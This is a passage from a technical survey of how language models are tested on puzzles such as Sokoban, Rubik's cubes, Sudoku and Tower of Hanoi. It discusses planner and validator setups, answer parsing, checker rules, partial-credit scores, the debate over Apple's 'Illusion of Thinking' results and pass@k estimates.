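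*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) applied a related search to one-box Sokoban levels, with the small model Qwen2.5-14B suggesting the moves. The program applies the exact rules, so the model never has to track the board, and its suggestions only influence which sequences of moves the search tries first. On a small level, a long enough search would find a solution even with poor suggestions. Scores from this kind of setup should therefore be reported with the number of trials and the score of the same search using random suggestions.

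### Checkers and planners

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, which pairs a language model with a validator, a program that checks its plans. The model writes a complete plan and the validator replays it. If the plan fails, the model tries again with the validator's criticism, until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, tried this with OpenAI's first reasoning models. They gave the models 55 generated Sokoban levels in PDDL, ranging from 4x4 to 10x10 squares, with one to four boxes. On its own, o1-preview solved seven levels (12.7%) and the smaller o1-mini solved six (10.9%). Llama 3.1 405B, the best of the older kind of model on Blocksworld, solved none. With the validator, o1-preview reached 24 levels (43.6%) after seven rounds, and the cost rose from $43 to $203.

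This doesn't prove that o1-preview learned from the criticism. If it had the same 12.7% chance on every level and every attempt, seven independent attempts would solve 61% of the levels. Real levels differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts would gain less than that, but they could still account for the whole improvement. They don't always help, though, since o1-mini had solved only one more level after four rounds than at the start. Unlike in the 8-puzzle study, Valmeekam and colleagues report no runs in which the models tried again without criticism, so the effect of the criticism remains unknown.

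If the validator is correct, the loop never returns a wrong plan, which matters more to someone using the plans than to someone testing the model. But the loop can hide differences between models. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GPT-4o-mini with up to 50 attempts solved 97% for $2.48, while the stronger o1-mini solved 94% in one attempt for $2.70. Reports of such scores need to include the number of attempts, and the scores measure whether a model can produce a correct plan, not whether it does so reliably. Both o1 models are now two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

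Monti and colleagues found that reasoning models failed in long Sokoban corridors, so they gave the planning itself to a program to test whether that would help. They wrote the rules of the game in PDDL, and GPT-5-mini read the character grid and wrote the facts about each corridor. A parser checked that the description was well formed, a planner solved it, and the model could correct errors over three attempts.

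The planner cannot miscount moves or push a box through a wall, yet accuracy still fell as the corridors grew. The decline was slower and more regular than without the planner, but Monti and colleagues call the improvement modest. Only seven of the 320 runs failed because of syntax errors. Most of the other failures came from valid PDDL that described a corridor of the wrong length. If a corridor has five squares and the model describes four, the planner returns two moves instead of three, and the box stops one square short of its target. Vertical corridors caused more of these errors than horizontal ones.

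This is the most informative use of a solver in these experiments, because the model still failed when the program handled the planning and state tracking. The remaining errors must have arisen when GPT-5-mini turned the grid into facts. This supports the view that many of the failures without a planner were also counting errors. A planner might help more on a level with several boxes, where reading the board is a smaller part of the difficulty.

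The parser could not catch these mistakes because it checked only the model's description. A program that replayed each plan on the original grid would have detected that the box was in the wrong place and could have prompted the model for a new description. A low score with tools can also mean that the model handled the tools badly. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did too badly in early trials for a full test because they struggled to use the tools, write coherent descriptions or stop after the permitted number of attempts.

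### Programs that the model writes itself

A model can write code that solves every puzzle of a given kind, instead of describing a single puzzle. In Thought of Search, a method by Katz and colleagues, the model writes two short functions. The successor function takes a position and returns every position one move away, and the goal test checks whether a position is solved. An ordinary search program then examines all positions one move from the start, then all those two moves away, and so on until the goal test succeeds. This breadth-first search finds a shortest solution if both functions are correct.

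A mistake in the code affects every puzzle. If the successor function for Sokoban lets the player push two boxes at once, the search may return illegal plans. If it leaves out moves that push a box off a target, the search may find no solution to a solvable level. In the original method, a person had to point out such errors. *A 3D Characterization Framework for Intelligent Sequential Decision Making* (2026) describes AutoToS, which automates this step. A program runs the functions in a breadth-first search and turns each error it finds, such as a missing move, into a new prompt for the model to rewrite the code. Another version tested in the paper uses one model to write the code and a second to interpret the errors.

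Breadth-first search works well on the 2x2 cube and small Sokoban levels, but it ignores how close each position is to the goal and soon runs out of time or memory on large levels. A heuristic is a function that estimates this distance so that the search can examine promising positions first. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, asked language models to write one in Python for each of eight planning domains. The prompt contained the domain in PDDL, two of its tasks, and example heuristics from two other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, a program tried them on practice tasks, and the best one was then used on 90 much larger tasks. Generating the 25 candidates with DeepSeek R1 cost about 77 cents per domain.

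Most of the searches ran in Pyperplan, a simple teaching planner in slow Python code. Fast Downward is a leading planner in much faster C++. The table shows how many tasks each search solved:

| Source of the heuristic | Planner | Sokoban (of 90) | All domains (of 720) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 24 | 120 |
| FF, a standard heuristic | Pyperplan | 31 | 243 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Pyperplan | 30 | 283 |
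| DeepSeek R1 | Pyperplan | 30 | 373 |
| Additive, the best standard heuristic overall | Fast Downward | 33 | 324 |
| Landmark count, the best one for Sokoban | Fast Downward | 43 | 295 |

Overall, DeepSeek R1's heuristics beat every standard one, even though they ran on the slower planner. In Sokoban, however, they solved only six more levels than a search with no heuristic. A good heuristic is hard to write for this game because distance can be misleading. In the two-box example in the section on Sokoban, the first push makes the level unsolvable but brings a box closer to a target, so a heuristic that adds up distances would count it as progress.

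Every plan in this experiment is valid, because the search makes only legal moves and the heuristic affects only how soon it finds a solution. The scores therefore measure how well DeepSeek R1 can turn an understanding of a game into useful code, not whether it can track a board. Schepanowski and Ling excluded code from their 8-puzzle test for this reason.

Letting a model write code changes the Sudoku test almost completely. A short program can go to the first empty cell, write the lowest digit that breaks no rule, and move on to the next. When no digit fits, it goes back to the previous cell it filled and tries the next digit there. Language models struggled with this kind of guessing and erasing, as the last section described, but the program keeps track of every guess. It needs no deduction and solves ordinary 9x9 grids quickly. Versions of it are easy to find online, so a model may be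 able to write it from memory.

A model that solves a 9x9 Sudoku with code has shown that it can write or recall a standard program and copy the clues into it correctly. It would score the same on easy and hard puzzles, so the test then depends little on how difficult the deductions are. Variants require somewhat more, since the model has to translate each unfamiliar rule into code, but it still doesn't have to find the break-in. Large Sokoban levels remain hard even with code, because no simple search can solve them. When a benchmark allows tools, its report should state whether the models could run programs, since this made a large difference to GPT-5's score on the near cubes.

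### One model, two test setups

The test setup can still greatly affect the newest models' scores. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

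The 100% shows what Astra can do in a setup that suits it, while the 70.3% is the score to compare with other models. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra was therefore about nine points behind Fable under equal conditions, but a table listing only each model's best published score would put Astra 21 points ahead.

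## Reading an answer and deciding whether it is correct

A language model answers in text, and a scoring program has to decide whether that text solves the puzzle. The program finds the answer in the reply, turns it into moves or digits, applies them to the starting position and tests whether the result meets the goal. A fault in any of these steps can change the score without any change in the model's answer. Such a fault is one possible reason why GPT-5-nano scored 0% on cubes that were one turn from solved, even though random turns would have solved some of them.

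Suppose the scramble is the single turn R, and a model replies, "First I tried R, but that leaves a half turn. The answer is R’." The answer is right because R' undoes R, but whether the model gets credit depends on how the program reads the reply.

### Finding the answer

A program that collects every capital letter naming a face would return F, R and R, with the F coming from the word "First". A program that takes the first complete turn would return R, which the model had rejected. Taking the last complete turn would give the correct answer, provided the program recognizes the curly apostrophe.

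Most prompts ask for the answer between tags so that the grading program doesn't have to search the whole response for it. If the model omits the tags, a strict program finds no answer and marks the response wrong, even if it is correct. Tags can also lead the program to the wrong text. In Sakana AI's published Sudoku-Bench runs, the prompt contains a tagged example with a 5 in r1c1. The model's first message, written before it has seen the board, repeats the format with the placeholder "rXcY: Z". A program that searched the whole conversation for the first pair of tags would read the prompt's example as the model's answer.

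The first five of those runs ended with no correct digits, but only one ended because of a wrong digit. In three others the model gave no digit. It left the tags empty twice and once filled them with a statement that the puzzle lacked information. In the fifth, it entered a 6 in r6c1, where the puzzle already had a 6. The digit was correct, but the prompt required digits in empty cells, so the program stopped with an execution error. Sudoku-Bench records the reason for each stop, so researchers can separate these cases from bad deductions.

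When a reply contains several possible answers, the rule for extracting the answer can affect the score more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same replies to maths problems. It counted 1,159 correct answers with a rule that required a set marker before the answer, 1,192 with one that took the last number, and only 720 with a looser set of patterns, which often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

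Taking the last answer in a reply works when a model corrects itself, but it fails on "The answer is R', not R", where the grader would read R. Accepting a reply if any of its answers is right would be worse, because a model could list all 12 quarter turns and be marked correct on every one-turn scramble.

Researchers also disagree about how to score replies with no readable answer. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) counts them as wrong, *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, and *ABCD* (2026) picks an answer at random. If 50 of 100 replies are right, 30 are wrong and 20 have no answer, counting the 20 as wrong gives a score of 50%, leaving them out gives 62.5%, and picking at random gives about 52% on questions with ten options. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* leaves them out on the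 ground that the model is at fault, not the parser, but that is a better reason to count them as wrong.

### Turning the text into moves or digits

The program now has R’ with a curly apostrophe. If it handles only the straight one and drops any character it doesn't recognise, it reads R, turns the face the wrong way and marks the answer wrong. The same fault can make it accept a wrong answer. If the scramble had been R', the correct answer would be R, but a model that wrote R’ would also get credit.

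Cleaning rules made for ordinary language can do the same damage. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 23,777 puzzles written by people, lowercases each answer and removes its punctuation before comparing it with the stored one. This is sensible for a riddle whose answer is a word, but it would make the cube moves R and R' identical.

The order in which a program looks for patterns matters too. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program read the verdicts of a language model that was grading answers. It looked for CORRECT first, and because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, it counted every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. As a result, a very small model scored 100% on general-knowledge questions, which the researchers knew was impossible because they had read some of its wrong answers. A cube parser that looks for R before R' similarly reads R' as R, though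 the result may look less suspicious.

A program can misjudge a Sudoku answer if it numbers the cells differently from the model. In the five-clue 4x4 puzzle from the Sudoku section, the second cell of the top row should hold a 2. A model that counts from one would write "row 1, column 2: 2". A program that counts from zero would put that 2 in the third cell of the second row, where a 1 belongs, and reject it. If the model had wrongly answered 1, the program would have accepted it.

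### Exact match and replay

Once the program has a list of moves, it can compare the list with a stored solution or replay it on the puzzle. Monti and colleagues used exact match in *SokoBench*. They also calculated prefix accuracy, a softer score that gives the share of moves in the stored solution that the answer matches position by position. An answer longer than the stored solution scores zero.

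Corrêa and colleagues used the validator VAL, which rejects a plan if any action is illegal in the state where it occurs or if the plan doesn't end in a goal state.

RAGEN is more lenient. Blocked moves do nothing, as in the example on the small board, and play stops as soon as the puzzle is solved. In another example from its documentation, the model's last reply is Left, Down, Up, and Left pushes the only box onto its target. The final board shows that the player hasn't moved up, although the square above is free, so the program must not have run Down and Up.

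Solving the corridor below takes three moves to the right. The table shows how each method would treat five answers, with R for right and L for left.

```
#######
#P_X_O#
#######
```

| Answer | Exact match | Prefix accuracy | RAGEN's rules | VAL's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, R, R | Correct | 1 | Correct | Correct |
| R, R | Wrong | 0.67 | Wrong | Wrong |
| R, R, R, R | Wrong | 0 | Correct | Wrong |
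| R, R, R, L | Wrong | 0 | Correct | Correct |
| L, R, R, R | Wrong | 0 | Correct | Wrong |

The fourth R in the third answer would push the box into the wall. VAL rejects the plan because that move is illegal, while RAGEN has already stopped by then. Prefix accuracy scores this answer lower than the answer R, R, which leaves the box short of the target. Prefix accuracy therefore can't measure how close a model came to solving the puzzle.

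Exact match is defensible in a corridor, where there is only one shortest solution and length is the only source of difficulty. Under RAGEN's rules, a model could write R 100 times for every corridor running to the right and solve them all without counting. In ordinary Sokoban, exact match would reject many good answers. For example, a player who has to walk three squares right and three down across open floor can take 20 equally short routes. Monti and colleagues acknowledge that their method is stricter than Sokoban generally requires, and they plan to check answers with a solver on maps that have several solutions.

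### Rules that the test has to declare

The program that checks a Sokoban answer can treat a blocked move as an error or ignore it. When the model gives its whole solution at once, treating the move as an error is more informative, because a move into a wall probably means the model is no longer tracking the board correctly. When the model plays one turn at a time, ignoring the move is reasonable, since the model sees the resulting board before its next turn. The program should still count the move towards the limit on moves, or a model could try any number of impossible moves.

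The goal can be required at the end or at any moment. In the next corridor, the target is not at the far end:

```
#######
#P_XO_#
#######
```

The answer R, R, R pushes the box onto the target with the second move and off it with the third. Every move is legal, but the box ends up against the wall and can't be pushed back to the target. A program that stops at the first solved position accepts this answer, while VAL rejects it. Similarly, after the scramble U, the answer U', R solves the cube and then scrambles it again. The training environment documented in InstaDeep's *rubiks cube* ends each run as soon as the cube is solved, so it would give this answer full credit. Stopping early suits a player who sees the position after each move, but a model that writes a whole solution should also have to end it at the solved position.

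A test may accept any solution or only the shortest. If it requires the shortest, it has to define length, because a half turn of the cube can count as one move or two, and the Sokoban solution with the fewest moves may not have the fewest pushes. A program can record whether an answer is valid separately from whether it is shortest. The results then show whether a low score comes from invalid answers or from valid ones that are too long.

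The cube test also needs a rule for whether a solved cube counts if it has been rotated as a whole. After the scramble U, for example, this rule determines whether D' is accepted as well as U'.

In Sudoku, the reply has to keep the puzzle's clues unchanged. The grid on the left is the puzzle from the Sudoku section, and the one on the right is a possible reply.

```
1 . | . .        1 2 | 3 4
. 4 | . .        3 4 | 1 2
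----+----        ----+----
. . | . 3        2 3 | 4 1
. . | 2 1        4 1 | 2 3
```

Every row, column and block of the reply contains each digit once, but two clues in the last column, the 3 and the 1, are swapped. A checker that tests only the rules of Sudoku would accept this reply. With such a checker, a model could pass every 4x4 puzzle by returning this one grid.

### Puzzles with several solutions, or none

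Comparing a Sudoku reply with the stored grid is reliable only if the puzzle has one solution. Seely and colleagues chose puzzles with only one. Without the clue in the bottom right corner, the puzzle above would have two solutions, with top rows 1 2 3 4 and 1 3 4 2. A program that stored the first solution would mark the second wrong, although the second also obeys every rule and keeps every clue.

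The cube always has more than one solution, so a stored answer is only one of the correct ones. *rg rubiks cube instruct 100k*, a published set of 3x3x3 cube problems from Reasoning Gym, includes the scramble U' D D' L U L' L' and the example solution L L U' L' U. Undoing the scramble turn by turn gives L L U' L' D D' U, which also works but is two turns longer. For this reason, Stojanovski and colleagues give each kind of puzzle in Reasoning Gym its own scoring function.

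The main answer field for this cube contains only the word "None". The code in *reasoning gym env*, a documentation page for software that connects Reasoning Gym to a model, converts the extracted answer to text before scoring it. In Python, this turns an empty result into "None" too. If someone reused the data with exact match instead of the scoring function, a reply with no answer could count as correct and every real solution would be marked wrong.

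If the random turns of a cube scramble cancel out, the cube is already solved and the right answer is an empty list of moves. A program that treats an empty answer as a missing one would mark it wrong. The prompt should therefore tell the model how to state that no moves are needed, or the generator should leave these cubes out.

Replaying a plan can prove that a puzzle has a solution, but a failed plan doesn't prove that it has none. If a test includes unsolvable puzzles by accident, as Shojaee and colleagues' study did, even a perfect model fails them. The Ecosyste.ms page for *gym-sokoban*, a Sokoban program, describes how to avoid this by generating each room through reverse play. A test that includes unsolvable puzzles on purpose needs a separate proof for each one. A program can prove that a small Sokoban board is unsolvable by searching every reachable position. Twisting one corner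 of a solved 2x2 cube by hand makes it unsolvable, because no sequence of turns can twist a single corner.

### How often checkers are wrong

Researchers have measured checking errors mainly on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, so the rates below are only a guide to what could happen with puzzles. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

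*Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together several studies of programs that compare answers by fixed rules. In mathematics, these programs had a precision of at least 0.99 but an average recall of only 0.86 to 0.93. If a model were right on half the questions, a checker with a recall of 0.86 would score it at about 43%. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025) attributes most such errors to differences in language, formatting and notation.

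Rule-based checkers also occasionally accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A checker with a similar tolerance for the number of moves in a corridor would miss the mistake that *SokoBench* tests for.

Pattern matching can work well for extracting short answers. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* found no readable option in 1.5% of 345,600 multiple-choice replies, although the share reached 4.2% for one model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked its parser by hand on 500 replies and found that it extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Of the parser's failures, 47% involved several contradictory answers. But *Checking the Checkers* cites evidence that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a standard set of maths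 problems, by up to ten percentage points. If researchers haven't inspected the extraction failures, a difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from how the models write their answers.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers ask a second language model to judge the answer. How well this works depends on what the judge has to do. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 judged solutions to olympiad maths problems and accepted right and wrong ones about equally often, so their verdicts were almost useless. Current models are far better at mathematics. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), even the small model GPT-4o-mini agreed almost perfectly with people when it only had to compare a final answer with the correct one.

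Comparing answers can also produce wrong verdicts. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, people checked the judge's verdicts on multiple-choice questions and found them too generous, so the researchers used exact match instead. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of simulators written by language models, compared judges with its own checking method. When one judge and the study's method accepted the same number of answers, 1.1% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, compared with 0.2% for the study's method.

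A judge can also account for much of the final score. On *Puzzling-Bench*, the tested models scored between 16.9% and 42.8% with text comparison alone, and between 28.3% and 74.8% when a judge also checked the answers that failed the comparison. A step like this is hard to avoid when people have written the puzzles and the answers are free text, because no rule can list every way of phrasing a right answer.

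A short program can check answers to Sokoban, the cube and Sudoku without the mistakes a language-model judge might make. To decide whether 20 turns solve a cube, the judge would need to track the stickers through all of them, which is the skill being tested. If it compared the turns with a stored solution instead, it could reject a different solution that works. EnvCommons' *Sokoban*, which describes a test environment with 300 training and 300 test tasks, states that the environment uses no language models as graders.

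Even a reward calculated by a program may not be a success rate. EnvCommons converts raw scores of −1, 0 and 1 into rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, so a model could average 0.5 without getting the top score on any level. During training, Stojanovski and colleagues give 1.0 for a correct answer and add up to 0.2 for correct formatting, but they leave this bonus out of their test results.

### A specification for a checker

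The following rules avoid the faults described above:

1. Save every reply in full, with the reason it ended, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a technical error. Researchers can then correct the checker and score the same replies again.
2. Read only the model's latest reply and take the last complete pair of answer tags. State this rule in the prompt. Count a missing answer as a failure and report how many there were.
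3. Give the model set words for "no moves needed" and, if the test includes unsolvable puzzles, for "no solution".
4. Read the whole answer with a parser written for that puzzle. Convert curly apostrophes to straight ones, look for R' and R2 before R, and reject unknown symbols instead of dropping them. Tell the model whether rows and columns start at 0 or 1.
5. Replay the moves on the original puzzle. Never rely on a final position that the model reports, or on its own description of the board.
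6. For whole solutions in Sokoban, treat a blocked move as an error and test the goal after the last move. In turn-by-turn play, let a blocked move do nothing but use up a move, and stop when the puzzle is solved.
7. For the cube, accept any position in which each face has a single colour, unless the prompt requires a particular orientation.
8. For Sudoku, check that every cell is filled, that every clue is unchanged and that the grid obeys all the rules of that puzzle.
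9. Record success as yes or no. Store the number of moves, and whether the solution is a shortest one, in separate fields.
10. Before testing any model, run the checker on replies with known verdicts, including a curly apostrophe, an extra push, a changed clue and an empty answer. Run a random player as well, and look for a fault if a model scores clearly below it.

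## Turning many answers into a score

The simplest score is the share of answers that a checker judges correct. That share depends on how many attempts the model had, how much it could write and which difficulty levels the researcher included. Some scores also give credit for nearly correct answers.

### Credit for nearly correct answers

Two models can both score 0% even if one misses every solution by one move and the other writes nonsense. Partial credit, such as the prefix accuracy that Monti and colleagues use for Sokoban corridors, is meant to distinguish them. But prefix accuracy gives no credit to an answer that is too long. If the solution is 100 moves right, an answer with 99 of them scores 0.99 and an answer with 101 scores 0, though both are off by one. All the moves in a corridor are the same, so the measure favours models that undercount. A model that always stops one move short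 averages 0.99, while one that is equally often one short and one over averages about 0.5.

Monti and colleagues also measure the distance between the player's final square and the target, ignoring obstacles. A correct answer gives a distance of 1 and an answer with one move too many gives 0, so the wrong answer looks better. The number of moves written minus the number required would be more useful here, since it gives the size and direction of the error.

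Counting stickers on the cube is no better, since 16 of the 24 can be in place whether the cube is one quarter turn from solved or two. The count can even rank a solved cube below an unsolved one. After the moves U and D', every face has a single colour, but only the eight stickers on the up and down faces match the original text, so the cube would score 33%, while a cube one quarter turn from solved would score 67%. A researcher who wants to give partial credit can use a table of shortest solutions, which gives the true distance for every position of the 2x2 cube, and count how many turns closer to solved the answer brought it.

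In Sudoku, a count of correct digits should leave out the clues. Otherwise, on a 9x9 grid with 25 clues, a model that only copied them would score 31%. Even a count of the empty cells can overstate how well a model did. The 4x4 reply in the previous section swapped two clues but still filled nine of the 11 empty cells correctly. Karasawa and Ichikawa counted the correct digits a model placed before its first mistake. That count depends on the order in which the model fills the cells, because a model that starts with the easy ones will get further before it fails.

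### The Apple study

Averaging over easy and hard puzzles hides where a model begins to fail, so many researchers plot success against difficulty. The best-known plots come from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg | 2^N − 1 |
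| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to N |

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and replayed every answer in a simulator. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek V3, which doesn't reason first. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium ones. On large puzzles, success fell to about zero for both kinds, which they call a collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks,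 which takes 31 moves, but the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a way that generalises.

### Objections, replies and re-runs

Days later, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can never get across in a boat that holds three people. Every model had therefore scored zero on those puzzles.

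Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. An earlier draft put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models rewrite the whole list after every move, but readers pointed out that they don't. The 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there. Lawsen argues instead that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. However, Lawsen ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model may have memorized.

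In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They note that the models already failed on River Crossing with three pairs. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. This is good evidence against the objection about length, because a model that merely stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list.

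Their reply about random sampling is weaker. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. DeepSeek R1 still collapsed at that setting, and earlier, at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with normal sampling. But if the most likely answer to a puzzle contains a mistake, a model at temperature zero will fail every time, while a model that samples will sometimes avoid the mistake.

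No whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives 18.2%. Shojaee and colleagues kept only answers in the requested format, so the total may not have been 25. A score should be reported with the number of answers counted and the number excluded.

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm produces the exact moves, so the collapse there suggests that the models have difficulty carrying them out. The Checker Jumping algorithm tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so that result is weak evidence about whether the model can follow an algorithm.

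In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. They used only solvable cases of River Crossing, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. A simple routine solves that case in 197 crossings, with one pair staying in the boat and ferrying the others across one pair at a time. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, which makes this routine impossible. The number of people is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

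In the re-run, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule. Meyerson and colleagues later got a weaker model through 20 disks, but they supplied the strategy and used voting to choose each move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a further test that stops at eight disks, which avoids both unsolvable puzzles and the dispute about token limits.

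### Nine puzzles with one result per level

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the Apple approach to nine kinds of puzzle, including 9x9 Sudoku and the 3x3x3 cube, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested six models at five or more levels of difficulty. Each result was a pass, a fail or a "collapse", which here means that the model gave no complete, readable answer. They also define a collapse threshold:

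λ* = the value of λ at which |dAcc(λ)/dλ| is greatest

Acc(λ) is the success rate at difficulty λ, so the threshold is the point where success changes most steeply.

This definition requires a success rate at each level, but Utsho and colleagues record only one result for each model, puzzle and level. Each model's rate is therefore either 0% or 100%, which makes any decline look abrupt. A model that solves 60% of level 3 puzzles would have a 40% chance of being recorded as failing that level, and its threshold would depend on that one result. Averages over the six models are smoother, but on any one puzzle they still change in steps of about 17 percentage points.

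In Sudoku, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed level 1, and no model passed a higher level. On the cube, all six models passed levels 1 to 3, and only DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 6. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with smaller puzzles, where GPT-5-nano solved every 4x4 Sudoku and no cubes.

The prompts may explain much of the difference. Utsho and colleagues list the cube's input as the "scramble sequence". A model that sees the scramble R U F' can answer F U' R' by reversing the text, without tracking the stickers, so a pass at level 6 may show only that the model can reverse a longer list. For Sudoku, the puzzle and the answer are strings of 81 characters, and one missing digit shifts every digit after it. Utsho and colleagues meant level 1 to check that models understand the rules and the format, so the four failures there could be formatting errors rather than failures of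 deduction.

### What a sharp drop can mean

Utsho and colleagues propose that a model using a genuine algorithm should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. But a steady rate of error can also look like a collapse. Each extra disk in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant chance of error per move, success would fall like this:

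| Disks | Moves | Success with 0.1% errors | Success with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0% |

DeepSeek R1's score of 18.2% on eight disks is consistent with an error rate of about 0.7% per move. At that rate, 3% of answers on nine disks would be correct, and a sample of 25 would contain no correct answer more than 40% of the time, so the reported collapse at nine disks is unsurprising.

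A constant chance of error on each move could also explain a result that Shojaee and colleagues found puzzling. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If the chance of error is constant, the timing of the first mistake varies widely between attempts and doesn't depend on the length of the puzzle, so it can come earlier in a longer puzzle by chance.

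However, a constant error rate does not fit all of Claude's results. Its nearly perfect answers on five disks imply a rate below about 0.2% per move, and at that rate a first mistake around move 40 or 50 would be unusual. Claude must have made more errors per move on larger puzzles.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes such curves to small errors that build up in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, rather than to a breakdown of reasoning. In this account, the output goes wrong only when the total error crosses a threshold. The paper's formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, one for the rate of these small errors and one for how many plausible wrong tokens the model could choose. The formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with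 some exceptions. *Faith and Fate* (2023) had already argued that independent errors make failure almost certain on long tasks, but presented this as a limit of transformers.

Even a perfect algorithm's accuracy can drop suddenly as puzzles get larger. A program that writes flawless Tower of Hanoi solutions at ten tokens per move, with a 64,000-token limit, would solve every puzzle up to 12 disks but none larger. A model that has memorised solutions could decline gradually if larger puzzles were rarer in its training data. The shape of the accuracy curve therefore can't show whether a model fails because it relies on pattern matching or because its errors build up.

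Showing the model the correct board every few moves is more informative. If its success rate recovers, as GPT-6.1's partly did in Sokoban, accumulated tracking errors probably caused some of the earlier failures.

### Several attempts at each puzzle

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one attempt per puzzle is a noisy measurement. Pass@1 is the share of puzzles solved when each attempt counts on its own. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a researcher collects *n* answers to a puzzle and *c* are correct, the estimate is

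pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. With five correct answers out of 25, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 71%. The model is the same in both cases, so a table that compares one model's pass@1 with another's pass@5 is meaningless.

Pass@k is a reasonable measure for a system that can check its own answers, since a short program can find the correct one among them. It can also reward luck. A random turn solves a one-turn scramble of the 2x2 cube one time in six if rotated solved cubes count, so random guessing would score 84% on pass@10.

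Shojaee and colleagues used pass@k to compare models given the same total number of tokens. If a reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens per answer and a non-reasoning model uses 1,000, the second gets ten attempts for every one by the first. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the two kinds of model did about equally well on this basis. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models kept a clear advantage, so their lead there did not come merely from using more tokens.

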